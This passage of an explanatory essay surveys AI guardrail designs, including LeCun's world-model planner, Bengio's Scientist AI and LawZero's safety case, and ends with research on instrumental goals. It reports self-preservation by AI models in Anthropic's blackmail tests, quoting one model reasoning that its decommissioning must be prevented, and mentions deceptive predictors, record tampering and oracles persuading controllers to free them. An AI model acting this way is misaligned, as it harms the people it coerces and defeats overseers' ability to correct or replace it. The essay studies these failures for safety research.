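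Better containment could prevent such attacks by any kind of AI. But if LeCun is right that the agents did what people had asked and still caused harm, the request left out something important. His own proposed planner, which searches for the best way to complete a task, would have the same problem unless someone had written a guardrail against breaking into other companies' computers.

*‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) describes AMI Labs as a Paris company building world models for industry. The company aims to build agents that understand their environment, remember, plan complex sequences of actions and handle new tasks without extra training. LeCun's 2026 slides also list "controllable and safe" among these aims. The slides mention healthcare, manufacturing and aerospace, and give the example of a jet engine with more than 1,000 sensors.

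Guardrails are easiest to write for this kind of machine because engineers already know the maximum safe temperature of an engine part, and a sensor can measure it. LeCun's longer-term ambition is much broader. In 2024 he predicted that AI assistants would mediate all our interactions with the digital world, where sensors can't measure many of the possible harms.

### Who writes the costs?

The most detailed criticism comes from Steven Byrnes, who studies how to give brain-like AI systems safe motivations. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) accepts that the architecture might lead to controllable AI, but objects that LeCun doesn't explain how to write an intrinsic cost that would achieve this.

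LeCun's suggestions include making the system avoid pain and hunger, seek new experiences, enjoy human company and respond to people's joy. Byrnes argues that the first few could work against human control. For example, a robot designed to keep its battery charged has a reason to secure its own power supply if it predicts that people might not recharge it. He says removing these drives would not solve the problem, because curiosity may be necessary for learning and many useful goals create similar incentives.

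The social drives are meant to balance this, but the paper describes them in only a few phrases. Byrnes therefore had to guess how a developer might build them:

1. People watch video from the robot's camera and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot.
2. A network learns to predict these scores.
3. The developers freeze the network and make it part of the intrinsic cost.

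Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people into beds and gives them an endless supply of heroin. The people are happy, feel no pain and thank the AI for continuing, so the frozen network might give this scene excellent scores. He doesn't claim the AI would necessarily do this, but he sees no strong reason to expect it to avoid failures of this general kind.

This criticism applies to one possible design, and Byrnes says LeCun may have had another in mind. It is also weaker against a simple rule, such as keeping a metre away from people. But a general assistant needs to avoid deception, manipulation and many other harms that are hard to measure. Making the cost function immutable prevents tampering, but it also prevents anyone from correcting mistakes in its definition.

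LeCun does not mention Byrnes in his 2024 slides, but he answers the general question. He proposes solving alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people intend, through trial and error and tests in sandboxes. He also compares writing objectives for AI to making laws, which already guide people and organisations. The comparison is useful, but laws rely on courts to interpret unclear cases and legislators to close loopholes. An AI's objectives would need similar revision between versions. Sandbox tests would also have to be better contained than those LeCun criticised in 2026.

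Byrnes and LeCun disagree most about timing. Byrnes wants researchers to solve this problem before they develop the rest of the architecture, because they might otherwise discover how to build powerful AI before they know how to make it care about people. LeCun expects gradual progress. He said in Seoul that an AI with superhuman powers will not suddenly appear and take over, and that with proper safety standards AI development is safer than building jets. Trial and error is reasonable if early mistakes are visible and recoverable, but it is much less reassuring if a system behaves well in every test and fails only once it has more power.

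### What the critic learns

The world model can look only so far ahead, and the critic has to judge what happens after that. In the simplest version of LeCun's method, the critic takes a stored state $s_\tau$ and learns to predict the intrinsic cost some time $\delta$ later by minimising

$$\big(C_{\text{intrinsic}}(s_{\tau+\delta}) - C_{\text{critic}}(s_\tau)\big)^2$$

The critic therefore learns which states have usually led to high costs. If the soup robot has stepped over a sleeping dog fifty times without an accident, the critic may predict a low cost for doing it again, even though the dog could wake up.

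The stored states can include ones that the world model only imagined. If the model wrongly predicts that soup will stay in a tilted pot, the critic can learn the same mistake.

Byrnes points out that both the critic and a learned intrinsic cost have to judge situations unlike their training data. The search can then exploit errors in these evaluators, which is a form of model exploitation. In Byrnes's example, an AI that likes seeing happy people starts editing films and finds a strange texture that its frozen cost network scores better than any real person's happiness.

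If the system adds its costs together, an error in the critic can also cancel out a guardrail. For example, if a plan has a guardrail cost of 5 but the critic underestimates its later costs by 10, the plan looks better than an equally useful safe one. A hard constraint would reject the plan if the violation happens within the rollout. For harm beyond the horizon, as with the deleted contract, the system depends on the critic, so the fixed part of its safety system no longer applies directly.

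Byrnes sees one possible solution to these problems, which is to penalise plans that are too unfamiliar. UNISafe does something similar for robots. Byrnes worries that the obvious versions of this penalty would stop a more general AI from learning and doing research, which a robot playing Jenga has less need to do.

### Constraints on predicted states

Even a perfectly written guardrail applies to the predicted state $\hat{s}_t$, because the real state $s_t$ does not exist yet. A plan that satisfies the constraint in the model can therefore still violate it when carried out.

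Designers can add a safety margin if they know how wrong the predictions might be. Suppose the robot must stay at least one metre from the child, and its prediction of the distance between them is never off by more than 30 cm. A plan that keeps them at least 1.3 metres apart in the model will then be safe in reality. But nobody can guarantee the 30 cm limit in unfamiliar situations, where LeCun's design is supposed to have an advantage.

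LeCun also suggests predicting several possible futures and planning for the worst. With $z$ standing for whatever the robot doesn't know, such as whether the child will run, the constraint becomes

$$G_i\big(\hat{s}_t(z)\big) \le 0 \quad \text{for every plausible } z$$

Planning for the worst case is safer than planning for the average. If the child runs in one future out of a hundred, the collision may barely raise the average cost, but the worst-case constraint rules out the plan. As with the proposal by Ma and colleagues, the difficulty is choosing the plausible futures. LeCun's 2024 slides list planning with inaccurate world models, and preventing bad plans where the model is uncertain, among the problems still to solve.

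The abstract representation can also leave out a hazard, which is a problem for the latent safety filters too. LeCun's configurator sets the perception module to extract what matters for the task, so a robot delivering soup may not represent a toy on the floor that it could trip over.

The representation may also change as the world model learns. In the comments on his essay, Byrnes questioned how an immutable cost could keep working if the numbers it receives gradually come to mean something else. A commenter suggested that the world model should change so slowly that it is effectively fixed within each version of the AI, giving people time to check that the costs still work. This is practical, but it would limit how quickly the system could learn from a changing world. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a longer reply that grew out of the same discussion, proposes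 changes to the architecture.

Byrnes also identified an advantage of LeCun's design. The world model and the critic are separate components, and developers know where each one is and how it learns, so they have more specific places to intervene than they would have in a single network that combines prediction, evaluation and action.

### Robot arms that plan in a learned model

The closest practical test of the architecture is V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model from Meta for controlling robot arms. Assran, Bardes, LeCun and colleagues trained it in two stages (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025).

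The researchers first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. It learned by predicting abstract representations of hidden parts of each video. They then froze this network and trained a second one on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The second network learned to predict how the representation would change after each movement of the arm. The recordings included successes and failures, with no labels to tell them apart.

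To give the arm a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The system samples and replans much as SafeDreamer does, but it favours the movements whose predicted result is closest to the picture. Writing $\hat{z}_T$ for the representation of the predicted final state and $z_{\text{goal}}$ for that of the picture, it minimises

$$\lVert \hat{z}_T - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert_1$$

which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of numbers.

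Assran and colleagues used the same model in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, with one ordinary camera and no further practice. The arm got within 4 cm of its target in three reaching tests, and it could also pick up and move unfamiliar objects. This is good evidence that a system can learn mostly by watching and then plan useful actions in a new place.

The conditions were still narrow. The arm stayed at a table, and to move an object it needed three pictures showing the grasp, the object near its destination and the final result. Each success rate on the object-handling tasks came from ten trials, too few to establish safety. A robot that fails 26% of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding in all ten.

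V-JEPA 2-AC has no guardrail costs. Its objective considers only the final predicted state, so a plan that brushes against someone's hand scores as well as one that avoids it, if both end in the same place. The team did impose a hard limit of about 13 cm on each movement, regardless of its predicted consequences, but they did this because larger movements were less common in the world model's training data.

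The experiment therefore tests LeCun's ideas about world models and planning, but not his claim about safety. The same is true of DINO-WM, another robot planner in his 2026 slides, whose planning diagram includes only the distance to a target. It is unclear whether any other published system has tested guardrail costs in the form LeCun describes. SafeDreamer has a related cost limit, but it applied to the average cost rather than to every predicted state.

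A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could place a fragile object between V-JEPA 2-AC's arm and its goal, then compare how often the arm hits the object with no guardrail, with a weighted penalty and with a hard constraint. They would also have to use objects and rooms unlike those in the training data, because LeCun argues that fine-tuning fails in unfamiliar situations.

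## Keeping the forecaster separate from the agent that acts

LeCun's design puts prediction, evaluation and the search for actions into a single system. Yoshua Bengio wants to divide the work between two systems. One AI, with no goals of its own, predicts what a proposed action would lead to. If the predicted harm is too high, the other AI is not allowed to carry out the action.

Predictive guardrails for software agents already separate the forecaster from the agent that acts, but they usually use general-purpose language models for both. In Zhao and colleagues' kettle task, the goal lowered the predicted harm. Bengio wants a forecaster whose estimates do not depend on whether anyone wants the task to succeed.

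### The Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call this forecaster a Scientist AI because it is designed to explain the world without trying to change it. They argue that an AI can dangerously escape human control only if it has intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning ways to act on the world. The Scientist AI is intelligent but has no goals, and it can only report probabilities.

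It has two components. The first, which they call the world model, generates theories that explain the data. The second, the inference machine, uses those theories to answer questions, including questions about what an action would cause. Writing $D$ for the data and $L(\tau)$ for the length of theory $\tau$ in bits, the probability of a theory is

$$P(\tau \mid D) \propto 2^{-L(\tau)}\, P(D \mid \tau)$$

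A theory scores well if it is short and makes the observed data likely. If two theories fit the data equally well and one is ten bits longer, it is 1,024 times less probable. To answer a question $x$, the inference machine averages over the theories:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid D)\, P(y \mid x, \tau)$$

No computer can go through every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate the average over them. The average matters for safety because ordinary training can settle on one of several equally good explanations. If only one of two such explanations predicts that an action will cause harm, a system that settles on the other will be confident that the action is safe.

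The Scientist AI also has to separate what people say from what is true. A note in the disk agent's records saying that the archives have a backup proves only that someone wrote the note. The system treats a real backup as one possible cause of the note and a mistaken or dishonest author as another, and it estimates the probability that the backup exists.

As a guardrail, the Scientist AI would work in three steps:

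1. It lists plausible interpretations of the safety rule. "Do not delete important files" might cover anything with a signature, or anything that somebody would miss.
2. It estimates the probability that the proposed action breaks the rule under at least one of them.
3. If that probability is above a threshold, the guardrail rejects the action.

Bengio and colleagues add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. It should also refuse to answer questions with contradictory or nearly impossible premises. The probability of $y$ given $x$ is $P(x,y)/P(x)$, and if $P(x)$ is zero, all answers are equally valid. An agent could exploit this by describing its action in a situation that cannot occur.

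The short-term plan is to build the guardrail by fine-tuning an existing language model. A Scientist AI would eventually be trained from scratch, because a model that has learned to imitate people may also have picked up human goals.

### Why the worst plausible theory counts

Averaging the predictions of several theories can hide a danger that only one of them predicts. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare the theories to a committee of equally wise people. One member has the right theory, but nobody knows which. If only that member predicts harm, the others will outvote them. The committee will never underestimate the risk if it follows its most worried member.

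Suppose the disk agent wants to delete an archive, and the forecaster has three theories. The numbers are invented.

| Theory | Probability given the records | Predicted probability of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Every archive has a backup | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Most archives have a backup | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| The backup system failed last year | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The average risk is

$$0.70 \times 0.01 + 0.25 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.90 \approx 0.065$$

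With a harm threshold of 0.10, a guardrail that uses the average approves the deletion. If the backup system has failed, the deletion has a 90% chance of destroying the archive.

The cautious rule uses the highest risk predicted by any plausible theory, so it needs a definition of "plausible". Without one, it would block every action, since some far-fetched theory always predicts disaster. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least probable. They keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. With $\alpha = 0.04$, the failed-backup theory stays, because its probability of 0.05 is more than 4% of the total. The estimated risk is then 0.90, so the guardrail blocks the deletion. With $\alpha = 0.10$, the theory is dropped, the estimated risk falls to 0.05, and the guardrail allows the deletion.

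They proved a bound for this rule. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory, $p^*$ the probability it had before any data arrived, and $T_\alpha$ the set of plausible theories. If $\alpha < \beta p^*$, then with probability at least $1-\beta$,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \tau^*) \le \max_{\tau \in T_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau)$$

for every action at every time. The result holds even if the data change as the agent acts. In the example, if the three theories started out equally likely, $\alpha = 0.04$ gives the guarantee with a confidence of just under 88%.

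This also blocks many actions that would have done no harm. If the probabilities in the table are right, blocking 100 deletions like this one prevents about 6 losses but also stops about 94 harmless deletions. That is reasonable if the files are the only signed copies of contracts, but absurd if they are temporary files. The agent can often avoid having to choose between blocking the deletion and risking a loss by checking whether the backup works, which would show whether the third theory is true.

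### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined how well each arm paid, so there were 1,024 possible theories. The agent learned about the list from its winnings over up to 25 turns. If a single payout exceeded a limit, the machine exploded and the game ended, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. They ran 10,000 games for each guardrail.

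With $\alpha$ close to 0, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. At values in between, the cautious guardrail performed much like one that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. With the averaging guardrail, the agent never died when the harm threshold was strict.

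The test therefore gives little practical reason to prefer the cautious rule. However, the test favored the average, because the agent's theories included the truth and gave every possible list the correct starting probability, and a real forecaster would have neither advantage.

It also shows how demanding the bound is. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a guarantee with 95% confidence requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, and the guardrail is extremely cautious at values that low. A realistic theory of a company's computers would be far longer than ten bits and would have a far lower starting probability.

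Another guardrail used the true theory, so its risk estimates were exact. Many agents still died when it allowed a 10% risk per action, because 25 such actions carry a combined risk of about 93%.

The 2024 paper also considers an agent that interferes with the record of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system records it. The two agree as long as the record is correct, so no amount of correct data will separate them. With a small enough $\alpha$, the plausible set very probably contains both until the first failure. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering as harmful, the cautious rule can block the first attempt to tamper.

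Bengio and colleagues list several open problems, including how to limit overcaution, how to find the most worrying plausible theory quickly, and how to stop the agent from learning to find loopholes in a neural network's risk estimates. The last is another case of model exploitation, which separating the forecaster from the agent does not prevent.

### What a proof about a model says about the world

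The harm bound is one attempt at a broader approach, which Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) describe in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that AI systems as dangerous as critical infrastructure should also have to meet high safety standards. Above certain levels of risk or capability, developers would have to show that a system is safe before using it.

The approach has three components. A world model describes how the environment behaves, a safety specification defines which states are unacceptable, and a verifier checks whether an action or policy could lead to them. For the disk agent, the world model could describe how each command changes the files, and the specification could forbid any state in which a contract has no surviving copy. The verifier would try to prove that a proposed series of commands never reaches such a state, or reaches it with at most a stated probability.

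A proof covers every case that the model includes, so it is much stronger than a series of successful tests. But it is a proof about the model. Suppose that at each step the model's probabilities differ from the real ones by at most $\varepsilon$. Over $T$ steps,

$$P_{\text{world}}(\text{harm}) \le P_{\text{model}}(\text{harm}) + T\varepsilon$$

If the verifier proves a risk of at most 0.001, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, the guarantee is only that the real-world risk after 1,000 steps is at most 0.101. Almost all of that bound comes from possible errors in the model. Someone has to measure $\varepsilon$, because the proof cannot supply it. The proof also doesn't cover harms that the specification leaves out.

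This makes the approach hardest to apply where people most want guarantees. Engineers can write accurate equations for a valve, but nobody has equations for how a person will respond to an email. In biology, even known laws may not be enough, because, as Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025, no computer can use the equations of physics to predict exactly how large collections of interacting molecules will behave. In an open environment such as the internet, the model may also omit something, such as a new program or an attacker.

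One option is to limit proofs to narrow domains, where engineers can measure the model's errors. When a guardrail rejects an action, it could hand control to a simpler system with proven limits. This is promising for a power grid or a factory, but much of a general assistant's work falls outside such domains.

Another option is to make the model conservative. A designer who cannot predict where a pedestrian will go can instead assume that she may move in any direction, but no faster than three metres a second. A proof based on this assumption covers every pedestrian who keeps to that speed, whatever her intentions. The robot will wait more often than necessary, for the same reason that the cautious rule blocks harmless deletions. It is also hard to find a comparable limit on what a persuasive message might lead someone to do.

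Designers can also monitor the system and stop it when observations contradict the model, as Cao and Bansal's filter does. But monitoring does not let them recall an engineered organism after its release.

### LawZero's safety case

Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build the Scientist AI. In July 2026, LawZero released a formal safety case for the forecasting component, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The work's supporters included ARIA, the British research agency behind a related programme called Safeguarded AI.

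The safety case depends on how the predictor learns. LawZero's predictor would learn only from a fixed set of data, unlike a chatbot trained on people's ratings, and no reward would depend on what happened after anyone used its answers. Developers also could not choose between two versions by comparing how well their forecasts turned out in use. The paper calls this consequence-invariant training.

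The predictor can still forecast the consequences of its own answers, and the guardrail uses these forecasts. It compares the probability of harm $H$ if the system releases an answer with the probability if it stays silent:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{P(H \mid \text{release})}{1-P(H \mid \text{release})} - \log\frac{P(H \mid \text{silence})}{1-P(H \mid \text{silence})}$$

If $\Delta$ reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer. A rise in risk from 1% to 2% gives a $\Delta$ of about 0.70, while one from 10% to 11% gives about 0.11. The measure is based on silence being the safe choice, which would be wrong if a doctor urgently needed the answer. Many small increases could also add up to a serious risk, so the paper suggests a total risk budget as a possible solution.

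An imperfectly trained predictor could still underestimate harm again and again, in a way that let a dangerous plan succeed. Bengio and colleagues bound the chance that training produces one:

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of randomly initialised predictors with similar training errors. $C$ is the most that training can multiply this share. To use invented figures, if $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

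The proof takes only a few lines once $C$ and $R$ are defined, so the argument depends on whether both are small. The paper illustrates why $R$ should be small with a hypothetical predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors make each mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$.

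The figure depends almost entirely on treating the predictor's mistakes in different conversations as independent. A predictor that fails to recognise one subtle form of manipulation could approve it in every conversation, repeating the same mistake 10,000 times. The paper says that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But it offers no measured value of $R$ to use instead, and it acknowledges that neither $R$ nor $C$ can be computed directly in practice. Testers could show that $R$ is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any would not prove that $R$ is small.

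LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance of producing a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. This summary is fair if readers take the conditions seriously. The argument does not cover uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, or agents built on top of the predictor.

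The predictor also has to explain its forecasts in words, as statements that people can check, each with its own probability. The paper acknowledges that beliefs the system can't put into words might stay hidden, so this only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Friedl (2026) proves in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that feedback on behaviour alone can never guarantee honesty.

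These statements do allow a useful test of consistency. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that an archive has a backup, with a 1% risk of permanent loss if it does and 80% if it doesn't. The overall risk must then be

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.80 = 0.089$$

If the model answers 0.02 when asked directly, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 will approve or block the deletion depending on how the question is posed. LawZero's training would penalise such inconsistencies. *Latent Coherence* (2026) investigates whether current language models avoid them without this training when they have to infer the unstated fact from evidence.

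The safety case contains no experiments, and LawZero is still developing the system. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip maker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and testing the system's core components. The Canadian and German governments are also providing C$300 million, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

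### Forecasts that bring about what they predict

A system that only answers questions can still affect the world, because people act on the answers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) considers an AI that is perfectly contained except for its answers, and warns that a skilled one with its own goal could persuade its controllers to release it. A forecaster without goals has no reason to try this, but its forecasts can still influence what they predict. For example, an election forecast can affect who votes.

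Accuracy alone may not determine which forecast such a forecaster should give. The 2026 safety case gives the example of a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The published forecast influences the direction, so any stated chance of moving up turns out to be correct if it is between 25% and 75%. A forecaster could give a 75% chance of moving up whenever the number is below 10 and a 25% chance whenever it is above. Every forecast would be accurate, and the number would drift to 10 and stay near it.

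Consequence-invariant training is meant to give the predictor no reason to favour one such outcome over another. In this example, a predictor that treats mirror-image futures alike has to satisfy

$$b(-z) = -b(z)$$

where $z$ is the current number and $b(z)$ is the forecast minus 50%. At zero it must therefore announce exactly 50%, which rules out steering from there towards 10. But a predictor that always pushed the number back towards zero would also satisfy the equation, so the symmetry doesn't prevent all steering. The paper requires symmetry of the training process, and ordinary errors can still make a trained predictor lopsided.

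Another approach is to ask the forecaster what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. The forecast then can't make itself true, at least within the imagined situation. Bengio and colleagues proposed such questions in 2025, along with a second Scientist AI to check whether releasing the answer would do harm. But people do see the forecast, so a prediction of heavy traffic that assumes no one will read it may be wrong once drivers change their routes.

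This matters less for a guardrail because it can predict what would happen if the agent carried out the action, which does not depend on whether the guardrail approves it. However, nobody observes the result of a blocked action, so false alarms are hard to discover and correct.

When several forecasts would each prove correct if issued, the 2026 design has ordinary program code outside the predictor choose between them, using a written rule that people can inspect. The rule might be to choose the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. This is a sensible way to prevent hidden choices, but it gives the system a deliberate influence over events. Even a published rule would be hard to justify for an election forecast.

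Designers can also restrict the answers a forecaster can give. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* proposes a "low-bandwidth" system that chooses from a short list of answers that people already believe to be safe. A guardrail that outputs only "allow" or "block" is close to this, and has far less room to persuade anyone than a system that writes explanations. But over thousands of decisions, a guardrail with a hidden goal could steer an agent by choosing which actions to allow.

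### Agents inside the predictor

A forecaster with no goals may still need to predict beings that have them. To forecast what a thief will do next, it has to work out which plan would serve the thief, and the result could be a usable plan for a burglary. A user could also ask the Scientist AI what an agent with some goal would do, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that using it this way would turn the forecaster into an agent.

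They propose that a guardrail check the questions and answers, and that the forecaster keep no memory from one question to the next. Having no memory makes it harder for the forecaster to pursue a plan of its own. They also call for security around the system and for legal controls, because a person could still supply the memory. The forecaster is therefore harmless only if its use is restricted.

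A harder problem would arise if one of the forecaster's own theories contained an agent. The agent might predict accurately, so that the theory explains the data well, and then give a false answer when that would serve its goal. Bengio and colleagues think this is unlikely for two reasons. Describing an agent with a goal makes a theory longer, and every ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less probable. Planning also uses computing power that the system needs for its predictions, so its predictions should be less accurate.

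The first reason is stronger than the second, because a theory that fits all past data perfectly and departs from the truth only later is not penalized for inaccuracy until it is too late. The penalty for length still applies, but nobody knows how many bits such an agent would need. Bengio and colleagues say the threat needs more research.

The cautious rule uses the highest risk predicted by any plausible theory, so a deceptive theory that predicts little risk from a dangerous action cannot pull the estimate below an honest theory's prediction, as it could with an average. A deceptive theory can still block harmless actions by exaggerating their risks. The protection fails if the deceptive theory becomes so probable that the honest one drops out of the plausible set, or if the neural network that approximates the theories is deceptive. The 2026 safety case tries to show that a deceptive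 network is rare, using the bound with $C$ and $R$.

### Could a forecast harm the people in it?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a different concern in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI might simulate people in great detail to study human psychology. If a simulation were detailed enough to be conscious, the AI could make it suffer during an experiment and then delete it once it was no longer useful. Bostrom called this "mind crime". Containing the AI would not protect the victims, because they would exist only inside the computer.

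The argument depends on the claims that a computer could have experiences if it carried out the right processes, even without a biological brain, and that predicting people very accurately might require those processes. If both are true, a safety forecaster would be an especially bad case, because its job is to imagine disasters. A guardrail that modelled 1,000 people for each of 30 possible actions would create 30,000 models for a single decision, and many would be models of people in danger.

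Some philosophers reject the first claim and hold that a simulated brain would not feel pain, just as a simulated storm would not make anything wet. If they are right, the problem goes away, but the question is unsettled, and the number of possible victims makes it risky to rely on one answer.

Safety forecasts may not need so much detail. Winfield's robots needed only a straight-line model of a person's movement, and SafePred describes consequences in a few sentences. The Scientist AI would favour short theories, which leave out most of what happens in a person's mind. But a neural network can still perform detailed calculations when it applies a short theory, and those calculations could become more detailed if people demand ever more accurate forecasts of individuals.

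Designers could forbid detailed simulations of individuals and have the forecaster predict how groups behave instead, though this would lose some accuracy. They could also add the creation of suffering minds to the harms that the guardrail checks for. That check would have to happen before the simulation ran, and it would need a way to tell which calculations amount to a mind, for which researchers have no agreed test.

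## When foresight gives an AI reasons to work against its overseers

Most of the systems described so far use foresight to protect people. But an agent that can predict the results of its own actions may also be able to predict what its operators will do to it. If it expects them to switch off, retrain or correct it before it achieves its goal, it has a reason to stop them, even if nobody designed it to value its own survival.

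### The argument from instrumental goals

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced goal-seeking systems would protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and try to acquire resources. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". For example, predicting that it can't win while it is off would be enough to make a chess program resist being unplugged, even if it had no fear of death.

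Bostrom generalised the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help achieve almost any final goal. His orthogonality thesis adds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so greater intelligence won't by itself give an agent good goals.

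The argument needs three premises:

1. **Goals.** The agent has a goal that shutdown or correction would make harder to achieve.
2. **Horizon.** Its predictions reach far enough ahead to reveal this.
3. **Ability.** It can find and carry out an action that would prevent the shutdown at an acceptable cost.

Suppose the disk agent scores one point for each day it keeps the server running, and its operators plan to replace it after $k$ days. It could write an email to talk them out of it. The email would cost $c$ points in lost work and succeed with probability $p$. If the agent looks $H$ days ahead, its predicted gain from sending the email is

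$$G = p \times \max(0,\, H-k) - c$$

With $k = 10$, $p = 0.5$ and $c = 3$, an agent that looks 7 days ahead predicts that sending the email would lose it 3 points, so it doesn't send it. An agent that looks 30 days ahead predicts a gain of 7 points and sends the email. The goal matters as much as the horizon. If the score also counted days on which an equally good successor kept the server running, sending the email would lose 3 points at any horizon.

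A better world model most directly strengthens the horizon premise, because its long rollouts are more accurate. It also strengthens the ability premise by helping the agent find a plan that works. At 30 days, an email with a 10% chance of success loses a point, while one with a 50% chance gains 7. A better model doesn't give the agent the goal, and it may show that resistance would fail or cause a harm that the agent's evaluator penalises.

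Philosophers disagree about how general these tendencies are. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He found a bias towards preserving its desires, as Bostrom had predicted, and towards leaving less to chance. But his results support only some of the tendencies Bostrom listed. Developers don't choose goals at random, so these results don't settle how an actual AI system will behave.

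### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested for such behaviour in a fictional company. In the first version of the test, which Fortune (2025) reported in May, Claude Opus 4 had access to the company's email. The emails showed that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers also prompted Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

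A month later, Anthropic published a larger study, *Agentic Misalignment*, which covered 16 models, according to Willison's blog post of the same name. The researchers varied whether the AI faced replacement and whether its assigned goal conflicted with the company's plans. In some versions, the AI had the goal of serving American interests, and new managers had other priorities. Nolan (2025) reported in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that models resorted to blackmail when someone threatened their goals or existence.

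iAfrica and Dataconomy (2025) give these rates:

| Model | Test | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Main | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Main | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | Main | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | Main | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Main | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Adapted | 12% |
| o3 | Adapted | 9% |
| o4-mini | Adapted | 1% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini misunderstood the original prompts, so Anthropic changed the scenario for them. The low rates in the last three rows therefore aren't directly comparable with the others.

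The models' written reasoning often followed Omohundro's argument closely. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model whose goal was to serve American interests. The model wrote that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so" and concluded that it had to prevent this. It acknowledged that using the affair could amount to blackmail, but gave more weight to permanently losing its ability to pursue the goal. Its prediction about decommissioning was correct, and the harm came from how it weighed that prediction against the harm to a person.

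Dataconomy reports that in a more extreme version, most models were willing to take actions that led to an executive's death when they faced both replacement and a conflict of goals.

### Objections to the test

The scenario is artificial. Few companies would give an AI evidence of an affair minutes before replacing it, and Anthropic itself called the lethal version "extremely contrived". The researchers also deliberately left the models few alternatives. In a statement quoted by Newstex's *AI models resort to blackmail when threatened*, they explained that removing the easy options would steer misbehaviour into one category, making models easier to compare. Such a test is a reasonable way to find out whether a model will ever blackmail someone, but its 96% figure doesn't estimate how often Claude Opus 4 would do so at work.

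A second objection is that the models were completing a story. Kutasov and colleagues now largely accept this. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, with almost no examples of an AI using tools on its own. They think that in an unfamiliar setting, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on how AIs behave in the fiction it was trained on. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. Omohundro's argument doesn't explain this difference, since an AI's name doesn't affect whether shutdown would frustrate its goal.

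This weakens the study as evidence for instrumental goals, but a blackmail email is a problem for the operator even if the model sent it because AIs do that in films.

The models may also have suspected a test. If they misbehaved only because they thought nothing was real, the rates would exaggerate the danger. However, limited evidence from later models suggests that awareness of a test can reduce misbehavior. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested. Its blackmail rate on the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%.

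### How newer models behave

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in this evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter post about the same work. It is unclear whether other companies' newer models have improved as much on the original test.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. A dataset with about 1/28 as much text, in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well as the best of these datasets.

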